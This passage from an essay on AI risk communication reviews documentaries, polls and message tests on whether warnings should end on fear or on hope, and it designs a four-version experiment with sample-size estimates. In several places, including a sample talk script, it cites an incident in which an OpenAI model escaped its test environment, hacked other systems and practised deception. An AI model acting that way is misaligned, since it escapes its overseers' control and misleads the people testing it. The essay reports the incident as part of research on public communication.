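MIRI still offers hope. It calls the risks "solvable" and argues that countries could check whether others were keeping to a ban. Only a few firms make the specialised hardware, and a single company, ASML, makes one of the key machines, so inspectors could track where the equipment goes. MIRI adds that more than 100,000 people have signed a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is fairly detailed evidence that the remedy could work and that others support it. The guide gives individuals less to do. Its proposals are mostly for governments, and it ends with a call for a serious public conversation. The Center's page offers plenty of tasks but less evidence that they would be enough.

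A director does not control which messages viewers see after the film. *The Day After* ended bleakly, and the live discussion that followed it offered official reassurance. A viewer who turns to MIRI's guide after *The AI Doc* instead moves from hope to warning, because the film calls for action and the guide argues that most of the popular remedies will fail. The guide might make that viewer despair, or it might replace a remedy they only half believed in with one they find convincing.

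### Warnings without the optimists

MIRI's guide follows a simpler pattern than the film, moving from warning to remedy without spending long on the optimists. Harris used the same pattern in a November 2025 podcast interview titled "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!" (The Singju Post, 2025). The first sentence of the title is the threat and the second is the task, much as in a standard fear appeal.

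This shorter pattern is easier to follow, and an audience can't mistake the speaker's opinion. But it leaves out the large benefits that AI might bring, and a listener who has just used AI to understand a medical diagnosis may feel that something is missing. The longer pattern addresses that objection before the audience is asked for anything. Its drawback is that the middle section may give a worried viewer a reason to stop worrying. If the optimists persuade people more than the filmmakers expect, the filmmakers have to undo that effect when they return to the danger.

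Nick Holt's documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026) opens calmly and then turns to warning. According to Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, the first scene shows the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, aged 78, spending his days among nature. The scene is charming until Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, says that "my main mission now is to warn people". *The AI Doc* also starts gently, but Holt's gentle opening is part of the warning, because the man enjoying the countryside is the one who is worried. Weitzman found the film enlightening, ominous and anxiety-provoking, and thought the people behind AI might be scarier than the technology.

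A reviewer's anxiety is not evidence that Holt has failed. Harris and Raskin have wanted "a *Day After* for AI" for years, and *The Day After* ends in ruins. They tell how President Reagan watched it, wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", and four years later signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to cut nuclear weapons. Harris cautions that the film did not achieve this alone. Reagan was also a very unusual viewer. He didn't need a closing list of things to do, because he could start negotiations himself. A bleak film might suit ministers and chief executives better than people who have never written to a politician.

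Harris's second model is *An Inconvenient Truth*, which ends with suggestions for the audience. Newsday quotes him hoping that *The AI Doc* will be like it. He admires both models, which suggests he cares more about how many people start talking than about which emotion comes last.

### Two futures side by side

*The AI Doc* nearly used a third pattern. The filmmakers planned an animated story inside the documentary, with its own screenplay, about one future in which people get AI right and another in which they don't. They dropped it after Broadway had edited elaborate versions from storyboards and temporary voice recordings.

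When two stories begin in the same place and separate because of one decision, their parallel endings show the audience why that decision matters. They also show what causes the hopeful future, which a montage of babies or a list of cures does not. This works only if people could influence the decision. If the good future arrives because an engineer has a brilliant idea at the last minute, viewers may enjoy the story but have no reason to act.

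The writer also has to choose two futures from many possible ones. Kwan thinks AI differs in this respect from nuclear war, which has one obvious worst case that a film can show. He says AI could go wrong in so many ways that you could make a million movies. A detailed catastrophe will frighten people more than a vague one, but a viewer who finds one detail silly may dismiss the rest.

A film with parallel endings still has to show one future last. On a web page, the writer can let readers choose, as Powdthavee and colleagues did with their reports and letters from 2050.

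Two endings of equal length can also suggest that the outcomes are equally likely, which few authors believe. A writer who thinks catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance and one who thinks it has a 90 per cent chance could publish the same pair of stories, and readers couldn't tell which view the writer held. Stating the author's own odds before the stories divide would solve this, whichever ending comes last.

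## Whether the findings carry over to AI catastrophe, and how to test it

Results from road safety or skin cancer messages may not carry over to warnings about AI. Students who watched Peinado's videos about texting could make themselves much safer by putting down the phone, but no viewer of an AI documentary can prevent a catastrophe alone. AI warnings also reach people who dispute how likely a catastrophe is, distrust the speaker and already have fears and hopes about AI.

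### A remedy that depends on other people

Someone deciding whether to call a politician about AI has to consider whether enough other people will call, and whether the politician could do anything if they did. Wiblin (2026) is optimistic about both in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, arguing that most people in the US, Europe and Australia already want more caution in AI development, and that politicians are afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. Wiblin also thinks governments could act, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex machines.

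Popular support is good material for the hopeful part of a message, but as more people agree with the listener, the campaign's chances improve and one more call seems less necessary. Sunscreen messages don't have this problem, because sunscreen works equally well however many other people wear it.

A speaker could also point to results. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, about 48.5 per cent of British politicians who did not already support the campaign group ControlAI backed its statement after a meeting. Only about three of its staff did this work directly, and they began with no contacts in Parliament. That is impressive, but politicians who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic, and signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. These were also professional campaigners meeting politicians in person, so their success is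 only indirect evidence that a stranger's phone call would work.

Local campaigns have an advantage here, because their supporters can see when they have won. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, compares the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. But the townspeople knew they had stopped the project, while people who help to prevent an AI catastrophe may never find out that they did, because they will see only that no catastrophe happened.

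Explaining a remedy for AI risk and showing that it could work may take several minutes. The remedy is then a substantial part of the talk, so the speaker has to decide where to put it as well as the fear and the hope.

### Odds that people dispute

Doctors broadly agree on how dangerous melanoma is, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers to nearly the same question from people at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. These people had chosen to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed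 largely unimpeded, so we can't treat the difference as a change of opinion since 2023.

Headline polls don't establish how worried the public is. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) both report fear about what AI could do, but someone who thinks AI could end humanity and puts the chance at 1 per cent may not be very frightened.

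People also disagree about the reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' beliefs about AI risk into chains of argument. Some speakers argue that a failure of AI safety would be irreversible, others argue that culture rather than evidence explains the public's fear of AI, and one argues that talk of extinction reflects male status anxiety. Listeners who hold either of the last two views will probably reject the threat part of a warning, wherever it appears in the message.

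For such listeners, the order of the evidence may matter more than the order of the emotions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script about AI. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs, moved on to catastrophe and ended with proposed laws. In July, many participants thought the catastrophe was speculation. For the August groups, Engagious added the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Many listeners were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

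This suggests that a speaker should describe a real incident before asking people to imagine a much worse one. This rule about order concerns what people can believe rather than how they feel. But Engagious added the incident without testing it in other positions, so it might have worked just as well at the end.

Arguments alone may change people's estimates of AI risk very little. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarises a survey of about 570 people, in which arguments for AI risk presented without counterarguments raised estimates by an average of only 1.3 per cent. With counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. If hearing the case for the first time makes so little difference, changing the order in which it is presented probably makes even less.

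### Distrust of the speaker

Many people suspect the motives of those who talk about AI, whereas few viewers suspect a road-safety agency of profiting from crashes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 per cent thought they did.

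Engagious ran into this problem in July, when its script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. A warning from someone who sells the product could be an admission against interest or a boast about how powerful the product is. One commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thought that a movement focused only on extinction would help AI companies with their marketing.

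Distrust affects the hopeful part too. Engagious also tested a script that promised great improvements in health, food production and the economy, and people didn't believe many of the claims. They also doubted the remedies, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation", and some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or governments to enforce them badly.

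A distrustful listener may also see an obvious emotional shift as a sales technique, as viewers of Lee and colleagues' mixed vaccine videos may have done. This could be a reason to keep changes of tone modest in an AI talk, whether they go from fear to hope or the reverse.

### Fears and hopes that people bring with them

Most people already have some feelings about AI, but experiments usually treat a message as the source of the audience's emotions. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 US residents to write down their fears and hopes about AI and rate the strength of each from 0 to 10. The participants matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning.

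Participants in the study by Moreira and colleagues named 86 distinct fears and 75 distinct hopes. They mentioned job losses 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times and misinformation 55 times. Some feared that AI would become uncontrollable, and many hoped for better medicine. Each person's hope rating minus their fear rating averaged 0.8 on a scale from −10 to 10, so hope was slightly stronger.

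An average near zero can describe very different audiences. Someone who rates both fear and hope at 9 scores zero, and so does someone who rates both at 1. The first person might find an AI talk overwhelming, while the second might need convincing that the subject is worth their time.

Existing hopes may also blur the difference between putting danger first and putting hope first. Suppose a woman who expects AI to cure her father's disease hears a talk that opens with extinction and ends with hope. She was hopeful when it began, so she has already gone from hope to fear before the speaker reaches the good news. A man who fears for his job may find the same opening irrelevant, and then resent a hopeful part about how much work AI will do. No order would give both of them the same emotional flow.

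Opinions about AI as a whole are mixed too. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, but only 35.6 per cent agreed that those benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it. A test of talks about AI should therefore measure listeners' fear and hope beforehand and check whether the best order depends on them.

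### Tests of AI messages so far

Since 2025, researchers have published several tests, some of them large, of messages about AI risk. Most of those described here compared topics, and none reversed the order of danger and hope. No published test seems to have done so.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages on six themes, including jobs, children and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. The researchers conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

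The result is a serious warning to anyone who plans to open with extinction, but the method measures only relative appeal. A person who found all four messages compelling still had to call one the least compelling. A single sentence about extinction also gives people no reason to believe it, whereas most people already know what losing a job is like. A longer talk could include evidence for the risk, as Engagious did with its story of the escaped model.

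*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports on a British trial from March 2026, in which the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and scored how far each harm made people willing to act. Environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests a relative scale, so 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The experiments in the group's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, compare different harms without varying the order of a message's parts.

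Talk of extinction does not seem to distract people from other problems. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people saw different accounts of AI. Accounts of future catastrophes raised concern, but people worried more about present dangers such as bias and disinformation. This is compatible with the British trial, because a message can make people more concerned without leading them to act.

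Kestin and Soares's survey comes closest to testing a full-length talk. Soares, who heads MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60 per cent bracket to the 60–80 per cent one.

The mean estimate rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The event may have had more effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. But there was no control group, only about half of the audience completed both surveys, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Because everyone saw the same programme, the surveys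 can't show which part of the evening changed people's minds.

Other researchers varied the wording or the frame. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it, including their views on whether humans might lose control of it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers tests of metaphors, values and ways of presenting the issue with 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that stories with an identifiable victim raised concern because they were more vivid, although this explanation rests on an indirect effect. The most compelling story featured a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent.

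Engagious found that in July, people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If most people will support safety tests anyway, a talk has little room to increase that support. Getting people to call somebody is harder, so an experiment that measures calls is more likely to show whether the order of the talk matters.

### One talk in four orders

To test order properly, researchers need a talk whose parts they can rearrange. Here are shortened, invented versions of the three blocks of a ten-minute talk. The danger block would last four minutes, and the other blocks would last three minutes each.

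**Danger**

> In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other computers. AI companies are now trying to build far more capable systems, and nobody knows how to make sure those systems stay under human control. If we lost control of one, it could kill everyone.

**Good outcome**

> Imagine a hospital in 2040. The doctors use AI to choose treatments. They trust it, as they trust the drugs, because the law required independent tests first. People still get ill, but a woman whose cancer would have killed her in 2026 goes home to her family. Humans still decide what AI is allowed to do.

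**Task**

> Call your representative this week and ask for a law that requires independent tests of powerful AI. The call takes two minutes. In Britain, a few campaigners met politicians who had not yet backed their statement on AI, and about half of those politicians then signed it. Tests won't catch every fault, but a law could stop companies from refusing them, as they can today.

Every block has to make sense wherever it appears in the talk. The block about the good outcome can't open with "But it doesn't have to end like this", because in some versions it comes before anything has gone wrong. This makes the talk slightly stilted, but it allows the versions being compared to use identical material.

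Three blocks can be arranged in six orders, but two start by asking strangers to call about a law before telling them why. The other four are the most useful to test, and the table gives the number of calls each view predicts.

| Talk | Order | End on hope | End on the threat | Order adds little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Danger, good outcome, task | More than late-danger | Fewer than late-danger | Same as the others |
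| Late-danger | Good outcome, danger, task | Fewer than standard | More than standard | Same as the others |
| Happy-ending | Danger, task, good outcome | More than dark-ending | Fewer than dark-ending | Same as the others |
| Dark-ending | Good outcome, task, danger | Fewer than happy-ending | More than happy-ending | Same as the others |

The standard and late-danger talks both end with the task and differ only in whether the danger comes before or after the good outcome. The late-danger talk is the closest to Peinado's hope-then-threat video. If the standard talk produced more calls, that would count against the idea that a late threat makes people think harder and then act. If the late-danger talk produced more, supporters of hopeful endings could reply that a believable task is itself hopeful, so comparing these two talks would not decisively test their view.

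They could not say that about the happy-ending and dark-ending talks, which present the same parts in opposite orders, with the task in the middle of both. If the dark-ending talk produced more calls, that would count heavily against the claim that people need to finish on hope. If the happy-ending talk produced more, that would count against the fear that a pleasant ending makes people complacent, at least when the good outcome depends on a law they could ask for.

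The dark-ending talk is also the only one that gives the remedy before the danger, an order Keller found worked better for people who had never followed the advice. If this talk did best, the cause could therefore be the early remedy rather than the late danger. Comparing the first pair, the late-danger and standard talks, would help separate the two explanations. If the late-danger talk also beat the standard one, the position of the danger would be the likelier cause. If they did equally well, the early remedy would be.

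A clear difference within either pair would count against the view that order adds little, especially if a second experiment replicated it. Finding no significant difference would support that view only if the experiment had enough participants to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

### What the test would need

The speaker should record each block once, and an editor should assemble all four talks from the same recordings so that the talks have the same length, words and delivery. A fifth group should watch an unrelated ten-minute talk. Without this group, researchers could learn whether one order works better than another, but not whether any order works better than saying nothing about AI.

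Researchers should randomly assign talks to people who did not seek one out, and record their opinions of AI a few weeks beforehand. They should also include everyone who starts the video in the analysis. If a frightening opening makes some people close the window, leaving those people out would make the talk look more effective than it is.

Researchers need to measure emotion during the talk. Engagious did this with its focus groups, and Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* includes real-time tests of five policy messages in Britain. One slider from unpleasant to pleasant wouldn't be enough, because it can't distinguish hope from relief. Viewers could rate fear and hope separately at the end of each block, but the interruptions might change how the talk feels, so a separate group of a few hundred people could do the ratings instead of the main participants. If the dark ending leaves this group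 no more afraid than the happy ending does, the main experiment would be a weak test of ending on fear.

The main outcome should be an action, since people often don't act on their intentions. Researchers could give every participant a link to a form that sends a message to their representative, and record who uses it. But if the link appears straight after the video, every video will in effect end with a task, as all of Peinado's did. Emailing the link the next morning would avoid this.

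Researchers should ask participants a month later whether they have contacted a representative again, talked to anyone about AI or changed their minds. They should name the main outcome before the experiment starts, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

A study with one speaker and one script would leave doubt about whether its results hold for other speakers and scripts. A second speaker with a different background could record the same blocks, and researchers could also randomly assign which speaker each participant hears. If the best order depended on who was talking, advice to "end on hope" or "end on fear" would be too simple.

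### How many people it would take

The number depends on how small a difference researchers want to detect. They usually express the difference as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, they need about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the 5 per cent level and 0.84 gives the 80 per cent chance.

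In Peinado's experiment, the average attitude score was 2.16 when the threat came last and 2.32 when hope came last, with a standard deviation of about 0.94. This gives a *d* of 0.16 / 0.94, or about 0.17. Detecting an effect that small would take about 540 people per group, and Peinado had 87 and 83. If the true *d* was 0.17, an experiment of that size had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

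| Difference to detect (*d*) | People per talk | People for all four talks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 174 | about 700 |
| 0.17 | 540 | 2,160 |
| 0.13 | 930 | 3,720 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 6,280 |

I would not plan around 0.17 simply because Peinado found it.

The estimate is very uncertain, and the true difference could be zero, so planning to detect a *d* of 0.1 is safer. If the position of the danger has the same effect wherever the task comes, researchers can combine the standard and happy-ending talks and compare them with the other two, which requires fewer people. About 785 people per talk would then be enough to detect a difference of 0.1.

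Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would also make effects on attitudes easier to detect. If scores before and after the talk have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment cuts the number of participants needed roughly in half. It would help much less with calls to politicians, because few people have made one before.

Measuring real acts generally requires larger groups. If 10 per cent of viewers contact their representative after one talk and 15 per cent after another, detecting the difference takes about 690 people per talk. If the second figure is only 12 per cent, it takes about 3,800 per talk. More people would sign a petition, but signing is a weaker test of commitment.

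Showing that order adds little is harder still. If researchers decide that any difference below 0.1 is too small to matter, they need about 2,100 people per group to have a good chance of ruling out anything larger. They also need to plan for dropout. If a third of people ignore the second survey, a group that needs 1,570 people at the end has to start with about 2,360.

These numbers are large for a psychology department but not for survey research. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI and jobs. Social Change Lab's proposal budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, or roughly $8 each. At $20 each, to pay for a longer video and a second survey, recruiting 6,280 people would cost about $126,000. A campaign group with a popular website could run a rougher version for much less by showing each visitor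 one of the four talks at random, though most of those visitors would already be interested in AI.
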